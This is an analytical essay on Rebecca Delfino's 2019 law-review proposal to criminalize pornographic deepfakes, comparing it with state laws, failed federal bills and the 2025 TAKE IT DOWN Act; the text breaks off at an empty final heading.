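# Rebecca Delfino's "Pornographic Deepfakes" (2019) and its case for a federal crime

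## The article and what it means by a pornographic deepfake

*Pornographic Deepfakes*, published in the Fordham Law Review in December 2019, is Rebecca Delfino's case for a new federal crime in the United States. It concerns realistic fake images and videos that show a real person nude or in a sexual act. Delfino, then a clinical professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, argued that no federal or state criminal law squarely covered such material, and she drafted a federal statute that would.

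In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user posted pornographic clips in which actresses such as Daisy Ridley and Gal Gadot seemed to perform. The user went by "deepfakes", a blend of "deep learning" and "fake", and people began using the name for the videos themselves. A second anonymous user then released FakeApp, a free program that let people make such videos without writing code. Its users chose a video, gathered hundreds of photographs of the target and ran the program on a computer with a reasonably powerful graphics card. The software learned the face from the photographs and mapped it onto the performer in the video. Delfino writes that before FakeApp, convincing work of this kind was slow, expensive and confined to Hollywood studios.

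Pornographic deepfakes spread quickly. In the law article *Deepfakes*, Spivak (2019) counts more than 15,000 subscribers to the Reddit board within a month of the first press report. Some Reddit users traded advice on making videos of friends, teachers and former partners. Reddit, Pornhub and Twitter announced bans in early 2018, but the bans were only partly effective, and by that August a pornography company was offering custom deepfakes.

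Delfino's running example takes its names from Shakespeare's *Othello*. Othello has many ordinary photographs of Desdemona, who never let him take a nude one. After they break up, he uses an app to put her face on the body of a porn actress in a video, which he posts with Desdemona's contact details. The police tell Desdemona that he has broken no law. They also doubt that she is a victim, since she did not own the photographs and only her face is in the video.

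### The law in the background

Most crimes in the United States are state crimes. Each state has its own penal code and its own prosecutors, whose authority largely stops at the state line. Congress can create crimes too, usually by tying them to interstate commerce, and anything that travels over the internet meets that test easily. In 2019 most states punished revenge porn, and no federal statute did so expressly. (Delfino gives the number of states as thirty-eight, forty-one and forty-six in different places, apparently because she drew on counts from different dates.)

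Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, no provider of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of material that someone else supplied. In practice, a victim can pursue the person who uploaded a video but usually not the site that hosts it. Delfino's example is *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), in which a woman sued because Yahoo had not taken down explicit pictures that her former boyfriend posted. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred her negligence claim. Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, however, which is one of Delfino's main reasons for asking Congress to act rather than the states.

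The First Amendment complicates a ban on pornographic deepfakes. Courts are suspicious of any law that punishes speech for its content, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court declined to strip speech of protection merely because it is false. A few narrow categories of speech, including obscenity, are unprotected. A statute against fake sexual videos singles out speech by what it shows, so its drafter has to fit it into one of those categories or write it narrowly enough to survive a constitutional challenge.

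### Deepfakes beside revenge porn

Delfino describes deepfakes as doctored images and videos that "convincingly map one person's likeness onto another person's body". In a pornographic deepfake, that body is naked or engaged in a sexual act. A footnote limits the article to face swaps, in which software places one person's face on another person's filmed body. Her opening pages mention fakes that make politicians appear to say things they never said, but she leaves these out of her proposal.

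Delfino uses "revenge porn" to mean sharing a real, private sexual image with people its subject never meant to see it. Former partners, hackers and phone thieves all do this. She takes her definition of the wider term, "nonconsensual pornography", from Citron and Franks. Their *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014) defines it as the distribution of sexually graphic images of individuals without their consent, which includes hidden recordings and recordings of sexual assaults. All of their examples are real footage, and Delfino extends the category to pornographic deepfakes.

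Her case for doing so rests mainly on consent. A woman has not agreed to appear publicly in pornography, whether her former boyfriend posts a real video of her or pastes her face into a fake one. Delfino adds that in both cases most victims are women and the injuries are similar: emotional distress, damage to reputation and work, and a risk of stalking or attack.

Some of the differences she draws are less convincing. She writes at page 897 that deepfakes may be harmless art, "whereas revenge porn is always a crime", but at page 916 she reports that New York had no law against revenge porn. Her example of harmless art is a clip of the actress Jennifer Lawrence discussing a reality show with Steve Buscemi's face in place of her own. That clip is not pornographic, so she is contrasting revenge porn with deepfakes in general. Delfino does have a narrower point, that people had tended to view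 even sexual deepfakes as entertainment or parody, and victims of revenge porn do not have to overcome that defense.

A more important difference is that a face swap, unlike a leaked video, reveals nothing true about what someone did in private. Delfino infers that no individual's privacy is clearly at stake in a face swap, a concession that matters later for her free-speech argument. She immediately qualifies this by adding that viewers may well believe the video is real if the target is a private person.

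Deepfakes also put more people at risk than revenge porn does, because a face swap needs only ordinary photographs rather than an intimate image. Almost anyone with pictures online is a possible target. This was largely a forecast when Delfino made it in 2019, but it has held up well. George (2024), in *Defamation in the time of Deepfakes*, cites a 2019 report in which 99 percent of the people in deepfake pornography were actresses or musicians. By 2023, a single photograph and less than twenty-five minutes were enough to make a one-minute video. George finds that private individuals have become the main target since 2019, and notes that 63 percent of the users of one deepfake chatbot uploaded pictures of girls or women they knew.

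### One victim or two

Delfino holds that both people shown in a face swap are victims, though most commentators had counted only the person whose face appears. Delfino reasons that the performer whose body appears may have agreed to the original film but probably never agreed to have someone else's face added to it. In court, the person whose face appears would have the problem that the intimate details shown are not their own, while the performer may be unable to show that anyone could recognize their body.

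The claim is strongest where the body comes from a leaked or secretly filmed video. That person was already a victim of nonconsensual pornography before the face was swapped, and the swap puts the footage back into circulation. The claim is weaker for a professional who consented to publication. Her loss of control over the reuse of her work is a real grievance, but arguably closer to a copyright or contract dispute than to what happened to Desdemona. Delfino offers no evidence about what such performers suffer.

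When the body is computer-generated, there is no second victim, because no performer posed for it. George describes DeepNude, an app that took an uploaded photograph of a woman and generated a naked image of her. Such software is trained on a large number of pictures, and the people in them might object to that use, but none of them appears in the result. The woman in the photograph is as badly off as she would be in a face swap. The two-victim claim therefore describes one way of making these images and does not follow from what makes them wrong.

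The definition also doesn't fit an image that starts out real. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025) is an interview study of ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia. One perpetrator described taking genuine sexual pictures of a woman and altering some to look worse. The face and body in those pictures belong to the same person, and she is a victim of both revenge porn and a deepfake.

Delfino's footnote on face swaps, read literally, leaves out both of these cases because neither uses a second person's body. Her statute may leave them out too, depending on how it defines an "individual". Researchers have since moved to broader wording. *There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) includes sexual imagery that is "digitally altered or entirely fabricated", as well as threats to create it.

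### The evidence of harm

Delfino argues that pornographic deepfakes injure people in much the same way as revenge porn, and her figures are all about revenge porn. Citing Citron and Franks, she reports that 80 percent of revenge-porn victims experience severe emotional distress and anxiety. She also takes from them a study of 1,244 people, in which over half of the victims said their naked photographs had appeared next to their full name and social network profile, and over a fifth said their e-mail addresses and telephone numbers had appeared there. Finally, she reports that 49 percent of respondents to a survey had experienced online harassment or stalking by people who saw the material.

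These findings probably all come from the same survey. Citron and Franks took both of theirs from an October 2013 statistics sheet by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a group that campaigns against online abuse. The 49 percent is in the group's *Revenge Porn Statistics* (2014), which reports the results of a survey that ran on its campaign website from August 2012 to December 2013. The October sheet was most likely an interim count of the same answers. In the final count, 1,606 people had responded, and 361 of them were victims. The 49 percent is a share of those 361, or about 177 people, though Delfino's phrase "49 percent of respondents" suggests a share of everyone who responded.

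The survey was also a poor measure of how common harm is. Visitors to endrevengeporn.org chose whether to fill it in, and people who had been badly hurt by the experience had more reason to be on the site. The Initiative warns that the sample was heavily female, and 90 percent of the victims in it were women.

A better survey already existed in 2019. For *2017 Nationwide Online Study of Nonconsensual Porn Victimization and Perpetration*, Eaton, Jacobs and Ruvalcaba (2017) recruited 3,044 adults through Facebook advertisements, with a quota for each state. They asked participants whether anyone had ever shared a sexually explicit image of them without their consent. Eight percent said yes, including 9.2 percent of the women and 6.6 percent of the men, a far narrower gap than nine to one. Eaton and colleagues do not treat their sample as nationally representative either, and they note a lack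 of published research on the consequences for victims. For deepfakes, the imbalance does seem to be as steep as Delfino supposed. George cites a 2023 report in which women made up 99 percent of the people in pornographic deepfakes.

Later work with wider samples also finds lower rates of harm. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a survey across several countries, 61.4 percent of victims reported at least one harm. Damage to mental health was reported by 33.4 percent, and women were 1.69 times as likely as men to do so. Some respondents said they had noticed no harm because the images were never shared. The 33.4 percent is far below the Initiative's 80 percent, although the surveys asked different questions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

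The evidence about people whose images were fake comes mostly from individual accounts. George describes the case of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist who in April 2018 discovered a pornographic video with her face in it. People shared it tens of thousands of times, strangers wrote to ask her rates for sex, and she went to the hospital with anxiety and heart palpitations. George also draws on a 2023 thesis by Victoria Rousay about fifty-eight survivors of sexual deepfakes, all of whom had removed or censored their presence online. One lost her job after her employer saw the deepfake.

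Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the same conclusion. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) reports that young victims describe humiliation, anxiety and a loss of control over their own image even when the material is entirely synthetic, though it is not yet clear whether the trauma follows a distinct pattern. The perpetrators in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* mostly sent their images by direct message to the victim, the victim's friends and family, or their own friends, which helps explain how a fake can do damage without reaching a public website. In October 2026, Flynn and colleagues still described research on whether deepfakes cause distinct harms as limited. Delfino's inference that the injuries are similar in kind looks sound on this evidence, but her 80 percent figure should not be used to estimate how often they occur.

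### Whether the article was the first

Delfino says in her abstract that nobody before her had both focused on how the law treats pornographic deepfakes and proposed legislation against the harm they do. Two other articles from 2019 make this claim hard to accept. Spivak, whose article came out that May, asks what legal recourse the people in these videos have, and discusses defamation, the privacy torts, the right of publicity, Section 230 and copyright. He looks to existing remedies because he concludes the First Amendment would not permit new regulation of the technology.

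Harris (2019) comes even closer, with an argument that matches Delfino's thesis in outline. In *Deepfakes*, published in the Duke Law & Technology Review, Harris argues that several tort doctrines and the recent revenge-porn laws cannot handle published deepfakes of people who are not celebrities, and that a federal criminal statute is necessary. Delfino cites the article twice, once for its count of state laws and once for the point that revenge-porn laws do not completely cover either person in a face swap.

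Delfino also relies throughout on Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron's *Deep Fakes*, which she read in manuscript, but that broad survey deals with elections and national security as much as pornography. Harris's article is the real difficulty, because it counts as a predecessor even if an earlier article must have both focused on the subject and called for legislation. Delfino's own contribution is a detailed review of the criminal codes of the four most populous states and a clause-by-clause draft of a federal offense that covers celebrities as well as private people.

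## Why existing crimes and civil suits fell short

In the middle of the article, Delfino reviews the existing federal crimes that a prosecutor might charge, and then the codes of California, Texas, Florida and New York, which had the largest populations and the most cybercrime complaints. She does not return to Othello and Desdemona after her introduction, but the example is detailed enough to test each law against. Othello took the photographs himself, with Desdemona's consent, and posted the video on several sites along with her contact details.

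### Crimes written for other purposes

Federal law makes it a crime to send across state lines a threat to injure another person. A video can count as such a threat. In *United States v. Jeffries* (2012), a federal appeals court applied the statute to a music video. Othello's video humiliates Desdemona and may expose her to strangers who mean her harm, but it is not a threat because Othello never says he will hurt her.

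The federal hacking statute doesn't cover Othello's conduct because it applies when someone breaks into a computer or an e-mail account to get the pictures, and he already had them on his phone.

Stalking laws come closer to covering pornographic deepfakes. Delfino reads the federal stalking law as requiring a reasonable fear of death or serious injury, and California's general stalking law requires a credible threat. Desdemona may well be afraid now that strangers have her contact details, but Delfino thinks such fear is hard to prove at trial. She also objects in principle to requiring fear, since this implies that publicly displaying someone's body is not serious enough by itself. Texas and Florida require repeated conduct, so a single upload would not count as stalking there even if it went viral.

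The federal stalking law is broader than Delfino makes it sound. Wang (2022), in *Don't Believe Your Eyes*, quotes another branch of the same statute, which covers online conduct that causes "substantial emotional distress" or would reasonably be expected to. That branch would apply even if Desdemona did not fear for her life. The prosecutor would still have to prove a course of conduct and an intent to injure, harass or intimidate, and Wang expects the law to be of little use against one-off posts or people who say they were joking. But Othello posted the video on several sites, out of revenge, with contact details attached. A federal stalking charge against him looks at least arguable, so his case fits poorly with the claim that the law offered nothing.

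California also has a misdemeanor that Delfino calls promising but does not return to. It applies to anyone who electronically distributes another person's identifying information, including a digital image, intending to frighten that person and cause unwanted contact or harassment by third parties. That is close to what Othello did. But because the offense centers on inciting strangers to contact or harass the victim, it would be much harder to apply to the same video without Desdemona's contact details.

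Delfino says impersonation laws apply when a post looks as if the victim made it. She adds that impersonation is criminal only when it serves a further unlawful purpose, such as fraud, and that people who post deepfakes rarely have one. This seems overstated, because by her own summary the Texas statute covers using someone's name or persona online with intent to harm, and New York's covers impersonation with intent to injure. Othello certainly meant to harm Desdemona, but proving that he posed as her would be harder and would depend on how he worded the post.

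Identity theft in California means taking someone's identifying information and using it for an unlawful purpose. Delfino considers it a useful charge because people who post sexual images often add names and addresses. She cites Kevin Bollaert, who ran a revenge-porn website and a companion site that charged victims $250 to $350 to remove their pictures. A California jury convicted him of identity theft and extortion, and he received an eighteen-year sentence. But Delfino stresses that prosecutors pursued him for demanding payment, not for the pictures. Othello demands no money, so a prosecutor would have to find another unlawful purpose for his use of Desdemona's details.

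Delfino doubts that judges could have stretched any of these laws to cover pornographic deepfakes. She points to a 2014 case in which Massachusetts's highest court held that secretly photographing up a woman's skirt was legal as long as she was not nude or partly nude. The legislature had written the statute to cover nudity, and the court would not extend it.

### Revenge-porn laws and the ENOUGH Act

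Laws against revenge porn come closer to covering what Othello did. Delfino examines three state statutes and the ENOUGH Act, a 2017 federal bill that had sponsors from both parties but never left committee.

| Law | What a prosecutor must prove, besides the sharing of a sexual image | Maximum for a first offense |
|---|---|---|
| California (2013) | An understanding that the image would stay private; that the sharer knew or should have known it would cause serious distress; actual distress | Six months, $1,000 |
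| Texas (2015) | No consent; a reasonable expectation of privacy; harm; disclosure of the victim's identity | One year, $4,000 |
| Florida (2015) | No consent; identifying information with the image; intent to cause substantial distress; no legitimate purpose | One year, $1,000 |
| ENOUGH Act (2017 bill) | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the lack of consent, the expectation of privacy and the likely harm; no reasonable belief that the image touches on a matter of public concern | Five years |

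Delfino finds the state laws weak even against genuine images. Prosecutors struggle to prove intent, victims have to expose more of their private lives to show harm, and the penalties are light. She raises four more objections to relying on these laws for deepfakes.

Her best objection is that these laws require the identifiable person and the exposed person to be the same. In Othello's video, Desdemona is identifiable, but the exposed body is the performer's. The ENOUGH Act allowed identification through information displayed with the image, so the contact details would have met that part of the definition. But the identified person also had to be naked or engaged in sexual conduct, and Desdemona was neither.

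Delfino also argues that it becomes unclear whose consent the law requires, and whether that consent must cover the original footage, the photographs, the making of the fake or its distribution. This is a real question for the performer, who may have agreed to the release of the original film. Desdemona's case is not very difficult, because agreeing to some holiday photographs is not consent to appear in pornography.

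The Texas and California laws and the ENOUGH Act all depend on an expectation of privacy, such as a woman has when she sends her boyfriend a nude photograph. Desdemona could not have had that expectation about a video she did not know existed, and the performer presumably knew that the original was public. As worded, those three laws therefore do not seem to cover the deepfake. Florida's law, at least as Delfino quotes it, depends instead on identifying information and intent to cause distress, and Othello supplied both. A Florida prosecution would depend on whether a face swap is a sexually explicit image "of" Desdemona, and Delfino cites no case in which a court had decided that question.

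Delfino's last objection is only to the ENOUGH Act, which excluded simulated content. She calls this a direct contradiction, since the bill borrowed its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal statute that covers "actual or simulated" acts. The exclusion could equally be a deliberate narrowing of that definition. Either way, it would have weakened Desdemona's case. A prosecutor might have replied that the sex in the video was real, but it happened to the performer, not Desdemona, which raises the problem of the split victim again.

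### The Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act

Delfino considered the one federal deepfake bill she examines no better. Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska introduced the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act in December 2018, without cosponsors, and it expired within days. It would have punished anyone who made a deepfake in order to distribute it, or knowingly distributed one, intending its distribution to "facilitate criminal or tortious conduct". A tort is a civil wrong, such as defamation, for which the victim can sue. The maximum sentence was two years in prison, or ten if the deepfake could facilitate violence or disrupt government or an election.

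Delfino thought the bill too broad because it covered any recording that a reasonable observer would mistake for an authentic record of someone's speech or conduct, which could include computer-generated scenes in a film. To address this, the bill exempted all activity that the First Amendment protects, but she thought the exemption so wide that almost any deepfake could be defended as parody. She also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, in which Sally puts her own face on a clip of President Trump at a rally and hands out copies at a party where the loud band is a nuisance to the neighbors. The bill might make Sally's joke a federal crime because a nuisance is a tort.

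Delfino thought the bill too narrow because it would not cover a pornographic deepfake unless the offender meant it to further some other wrong. Whether it would cover Othello's video depends on tort law. If posting the video is itself a tort against Desdemona, as Wang argues, a prosecutor could argue that Othello intended tortious conduct, although it is odd to say that an act facilitates itself. Delfino answers in a footnote that existing remedies are so inadequate, and so hard to prove, that a successful prosecution would be unlikely. Her criticism of the bill therefore rests partly on her low opinion of civil suits.

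### Suing instead of prosecuting

There are four reasons for that opinion. If Othello has no money to pay damages, the threat of a lawsuit will not deter him. Investigation and litigation are expensive. Desdemona would have to sue under her own name and draw more attention to the video. Even if she won, the video might stay online, because a judgment against Othello does not bind the sites that host it and Section 230 protects those sites from most lawsuits.

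On the last point, Delfino relies on *Barnes v. Yahoo!* and says the same result "would certainly follow" for a deepfake. The negligence claim failed, but the court let Barnes pursue a separate claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to remove the pictures. That would help Desdemona only if a site had made her such a promise.

Copyright offers a way around Section 230, since websites routinely remove material when a copyright owner complains, but it does not suit this case either because Othello took the photographs and presumably owns the copyright. Wang points out that even a woman who took the source pictures herself did not take the fake one. However, Delfino notes that the large platforms had their own procedures for reporting nonconsensual pornography, which Desdemona could use without owning the copyright.

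A criminal law would fix some of the problems with civil suits, since a defendant with no money can still go to prison and the state pays for the case. It would do less about anonymity, which Delfino lists among the obstacles to suing. She says that many sites allow anonymous accounts and that software such as Tor can make an uploader untraceable. The police would have to find the uploader too. They have better tools than a private plaintiff, but Wang gives reasons to doubt that they will use them. Local departments sometimes tell victims that the conduct is legal or outside their jurisdiction, and some FBI agents have said that such cases do not concern national security and that they cannot help. When Holly Jacobs, who later founded a campaign against revenge porn, reported that her nude photographs were online, the police said they could do nothing because she was an adult and her former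 boyfriend had not stolen the photographs.

Nor does a conviction take a video down, and Section 230 blocks state criminal cases against websites as well as civil ones.

Wang argues that tort law is the better remedy and favors a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Desdemona would have to show that Othello's conduct was extreme and outrageous, that he acted intentionally or recklessly, and that he caused her severe distress. Women have won such cases over genuine images. One court awarded $425,000 against a man who had posted nude pictures of his former girlfriend on twenty-three websites, and another plaintiff won $6.4 million. These awards show that judges accept the theory, but not that either plaintiff collected the money. Wang also concedes that many courts want some bodily harm as well as distress, and assumes that the victim can identify the defendant and that the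 defendant lives in the United States.

Other supporters of civil suits doubt that existing torts are enough. Kocsis (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallowfakes, and the Need for a Private Right of Action*, considers emotional distress harder to prove than defamation, and notes that a defamation claim fails if nobody could have believed the deepfake was real. Kocsis wants Congress to create a specific right to sue, and praises a California statute that makes the losing defendant pay the victim's legal fees. Such a rule partly answers Delfino's point about cost.

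Suing is more realistic than Delfino allows for a victim like Desdemona, who knows who did it. Her situation may also be common. Rosen (2025), writing about survivors of intimate partner violence, observes that abusers already have plenty of photographs to use and can use deepfakes to control a former partner long after the relationship ends. Civil suits do much less for someone whose attacker is a stranger behind an anonymous account. A criminal statute would also do much less for that victim unless the police were willing to investigate.

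### What the states did in 2019

Delfino's statement that no state criminalized deepfakes (p. 909) was out of date when the article appeared in December 2019. Virginia had extended its revenge-porn law that July to cover images created or altered to depict a real person. The offense is a misdemeanor, and Wang reports that it carries up to twelve months in jail and a $2,500 fine.

Texas had also made some deepfakes a crime by then, but the law would not have helped Desdemona. It covers videos made to injure a candidate or influence an election and published within thirty days of the vote. Delfino does not mention it in her survey of Texas law.

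Delfino describes California's Assembly Bill 602 as awaiting the governor's decision, but Governor Gavin Newsom had signed it in October. The bill began as a criminal measure, but amendments turned it into a right to sue. A second bill, which would have made pornographic deepfakes a crime, was still in committee, so California does not contradict her claim about criminal law. The new statute did solve her problem of the split victim. As Kocsis explains, its "depicted individual" is the person who appears, because of digital alteration, to be doing something they never did. The law protects that person whether the naked body belongs to someone else or is computer-generated.

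Delfino's clearest mistake is about New York, which she lists among twelve states with no revenge porn crime. She describes a bill that died there in 2018, but the state enacted such a law in July 2019. She also gives conflicting counts of the states with these laws. The figure of twelve comes from her lowest count, and her highest would leave only four states without one. However, the New York law covered genuine images, so it probably didn't help Desdemona.

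These errors undercut the statement that no state had acted, but they weaken the argument for a national law less. None of the four largest states had made Othello's conduct a specific crime, and Desdemona's protection depended on where she and Othello lived.

### The position in 2026

By January 2024, only ten states had laws explicitly covering deepfake pornography, and most of those that made it a crime had done so by widening their definition of revenge porn. Most states have since passed such a law. Safaryn (2026) concludes in *The Deepfake Dilemma* that state legislatures are leading the movement to recognize and criminalize this material, although the TAKE IT DOWN Act created a federal crime in May 2025.

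When Congress renewed the Violence Against Women Act in 2022, it gave people the right to sue in federal court over the disclosure of their intimate images without consent, but that right probably does not extend to fakes. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks where members of Congress stand on the bill, describes the 2022 law as covering real images and says the DEFIANCE Act would expand it.

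The DEFIANCE Act would let Desdemona sue anyone who knowingly made or shared the video, or who requested and received it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented. Labeling the video as fake would be no defense. She could claim $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and she would have ten years to sue. Courts could order the defendant to delete the images and pay her legal fees, and could let her use a pseudonym. These provisions address Delfino's objections about cost and publicity. But Desdemona still could not collect from a defendant with no money, and an order against Othello would not reach copies on other people's sites.

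The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act on January 13, 2026, but the House had not voted on it by early December. On November 17, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026) that Hilton had returned to Washington to press for a vote. She says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online. Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start again if the House breaks in December without voting.

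## The proposed federal crime and the one Congress enacted

Delfino wanted Congress, rather than the states, to pass a criminal statute she called the Pornographic Deepfake Criminalization Act. Her main practical reason (pp. 927–28) was that deepfakes cross state lines. Othello may live in one state and Desdemona in another, and the video is available everywhere. A national law would protect Desdemona even if her own state had done nothing, so the police could no longer tell her that Othello had broken no law. She would also have help from the FBI and federal prosecutors, who have more money and expertise than a local police department. A federal crime would also mark the harm as serious, which Delfino thought would encourage search engines and websites to deal with deepfakes voluntarily, as some had with child pornography.

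Her other reason was Section 230's exception for federal crimes, which doesn't achieve much unless Congress writes a crime that a website can commit. One of the proposed Act's most aggressive clauses creates such a crime.

### What the proposed Act would punish

Delfino took her definition of a deepfake almost word for word from the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act. The definition covers any image, video or recording that would "falsely appear to a reasonable observer" to be authentic. She limited the crime to pornographic deepfakes, meaning those that show someone engaging or appearing to engage in sexual conduct, or that show genitals or a woman's nipples. Her proposal therefore covers simulated sex, which the ENOUGH Act does not.

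Delfino's proposed law would make it a crime to knowingly use the internet, or another facility of interstate commerce, to create or distribute a pornographic deepfake. The prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant knew or recklessly disregarded both that a person shown had not consented to this use of their image and that distribution could harm them. The prosecutor would not have to prove actual harm. Delfino offers recklessness as a compromise, because requiring intent to harm would leave some victims unprotected, while groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union had opposed laws without that requirement. The prosecutor would also have to show that the defendant had no reasonable belief that distribution touched on a matter of public concern.

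Most of Delfino's proposed crime comes from the ENOUGH Act, including the maximum sentence of five years, which she raised to ten for a repeat offense or a deepfake that shows a minor. She dropped the act's requirement that the exposed person be identifiable and its requirement of an expectation of privacy, which a deepfake could not satisfy. She also took the idea of punishing the maker of a deepfake from the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act, but rejected its condition that the offender intend to further some other crime or civil wrong.

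The proposed Act defines an "individual" as a person whose body or face is depicted, so the performer in Othello's video, even if nobody could recognize her, is a victim alongside Desdemona. The Act also covers more than the face swaps in Delfino's footnote. An altered version of a genuine nude photograph seems to qualify, and so does a computer-generated video of Desdemona having sex, because the text includes anyone "depicted to be" engaging in sexual conduct. A generated picture that merely shows her topless is less certain. The nudity clause lacks that phrase and requires the visible nipples to be those of an individual, but generated nipples belong to nobody. A prosecutor could reply that viewers would take them for Desdemona's, but a few more words in the definition would have settled the point.

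Threatening to make or share a pornographic deepfake would carry the same penalties as making or sharing one, even if the threat was not part of an extortion attempt. The law would apply abroad if the defendant or a person depicted was an American citizen or permanent resident. Prosecutors could bring the case where the victim lived, so Desdemona would not face a trial in a distant state if Othello had moved to one.

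The clause on websites is harder to defend. The ENOUGH Act exempted online services unless they solicited illegal images, or "knowingly and predominantly" distributed images that they actually knew to be illegal. Delfino removed "predominantly" and made reckless distribution enough, so a large general-purpose site could commit a federal crime by ignoring obvious warnings about one video. She hoped this would lead sites to screen what users post. But she had criticized the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act for putting so much liability on distributors that they might remove legitimate material. That bill required actual knowledge that a recording was fake, so her recklessness standard gives websites even more reason to delete videos before checking whether they are illegal.

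The proposed Act would also let courts order a deepfake destroyed, make a website take it down, and award the victim damages or restitution and legal fees. Unlike a civil judgment against Othello, such an order could bind the sites that host the video. It is unclear from the text whether Desdemona could ask for an order herself or would need a prosecutor to bring a case first, and whether she would have to wait for a conviction. Delfino did not expect the statute to work alone, and she also called for training for police and judges, lessons in schools and workplaces, and better software for detecting fakes.

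### Hard cases for the draft

Suppose Othello makes the video, watches it alone and never shares it. The proposed Act punishes creation, but its harm clause covers only harm that "the distribution could cause", and its public-concern clause refers to a belief that "such distribution" touches on a public matter. The Act could be read to make Othello guilty, because he knew the video would hurt Desdemona if it got out, or innocent, because both clauses presuppose an actual or planned distribution. Delfino clearly wanted to criminalize creation, since she lists it among the statute's purposes, but courts tend to resolve real ambiguity in a criminal law in the defendant's favor.

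Oddly, the first reading would also deny the protection of the public-concern clause to someone who never thought of sharing a deepfake, because he has no belief about whether sharing it would serve the public. A person who published the same video might be protected. The Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act avoided this problem by punishing only those who created a deepfake "with the intent to distribute" it. If Delfino had kept those words, her proposal would not have covered purely private cases, but those are the hardest to detect, and punishing them is probably the hardest restriction on speech to defend.

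If Othello instead posts the video with "FAKE" written across it, he can argue that no reasonable observer would think it authentic. The proposed Act covers deepfakes in a modified format, "such as with a filter or text overlay", but that clause applies only to something that already meets the definition of a deepfake, and a clear enough label may prevent that. The Reddit videos that first drew attention to deepfakes raise the same problem, because users who watched one of Gal Gadot on a board devoted to deepfakes presumably knew it was fake. A court could avoid this result by judging the video apart from its label and setting, but the Act doesn't require it to.

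In the third case, a couple put their own faces on the bodies in a commercial pornographic film and send the result to a few friends. The couple have consented but the performers have not, and Delfino's commentary makes clear that it is enough for either the person whose face appears or the person whose body appears not to have consented. The couple's best defense, which might well succeed, is that they did not recklessly disregard any harm to the performers, whom their friends could not recognize. Still, a five-year felony is a strange response to what looks more like a copyright problem, and it follows from treating everyone whose body appears as a victim.

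The proposed Act also has a gap for people who mistake a deepfake for a real video. It covers only fakes, and in 2019 no federal law expressly punished revenge porn. If "knowingly" requires a defendant to know that the video is fake, a man who forwarded a deepfake would have a defense if he thought it was a genuine leaked video, even though knowingly sharing a genuine one would be just as cruel.

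### What Congress enacted

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) closes that last gap by covering both real and fake images. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal briefing for members of Congress, counts seven offenses: four for publishing real or fake images of adults or minors, and three for different kinds of threat.

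| | The proposed Act | TAKE IT DOWN Act (fakes) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Creating or distributing | Publishing online; creation alone is not a crime |
| Mental state | Knowledge or reckless disregard of the lack of consent and the possible harm | Knowing publication; for minors, also intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade, or to arouse |
| Harm | Possible harm is enough | For adults, intended or actual harm; for minors, no separate requirement |
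| Maximum sentence | 5 years; 10 for a repeat offense or a minor | 2 years; 3 for a minor |
| Threats | Same as the main offense | 18 months; 30 months for a minor |
| Removal | By court order | Within 48 hours of a valid request; the Federal Trade Commission enforces this |

The similarities are not evidence that Congress drew on the article. Congress took its definition of an intimate image from the 2022 law that lets people sue over leaked pictures.

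Othello's video fits the new offense well. Desdemona did not consent, her face is visible, the video concerns no public matter, and he posted it to hurt her. Because the prosecutor can rely on his intent, Desdemona does not have to prove her distress in court. That requirement was one of Delfino's objections to the state revenge-porn laws. But someone who posts fakes of an actress for fun or money may not intend to harm her. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the publication caused her psychological, financial or reputational harm, so the proposed Act would be easier to use in that case.

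The couple with the commercial film would also avoid prosecution under the law Congress enacted. A victim must be identifiable, through a face, a likeness or another distinguishing feature such as a birthmark, and must not have voluntarily exposed what is shown in a public or commercial setting. Most professional performers would fail one or both tests. A woman whose secretly filmed body appears in a face swap might pass them if she has a recognizable birthmark. This rule seems better than the proposed Act's because it distinguishes between professional performers and people filmed secretly, based on what happened to each.

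The new law does not clearly handle labeled fakes better. It covers a fake only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable" from a real image. A defendant could argue that the whole includes the label "FAKE", while a prosecutor could say that the label does not change how real the picture looks.

The word "publish" may cause more trouble, because neither the Act nor the statute it amends defines it. The Congressional Research Service thinks a court could hold that sending an image to one person by e-mail or direct message is not publishing. At least one federal court has taken a broader view, in a case about Twitter's direct messages under another part of the same communications statute. The difference matters for deepfakes because the perpetrators interviewed in Australia mostly sent theirs by direct message. If Othello sent the video only to Desdemona's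 employer, he would clearly have distributed it under the proposed Act but might not have published it under the law Congress passed.

Congress was more cautious about websites too. Section 230 doesn't protect them against the new crimes, but a site commits one only if it knowingly publishes the image. According to the Congressional Research Service, that usually means actually knowing what the material is, although courts sometimes accept deliberate blindness instead. A 1996 defense also protects companies that only provide access to a network they do not control. It probably helps an internet provider more than a social media company that runs its own site.

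### The first prosecutions

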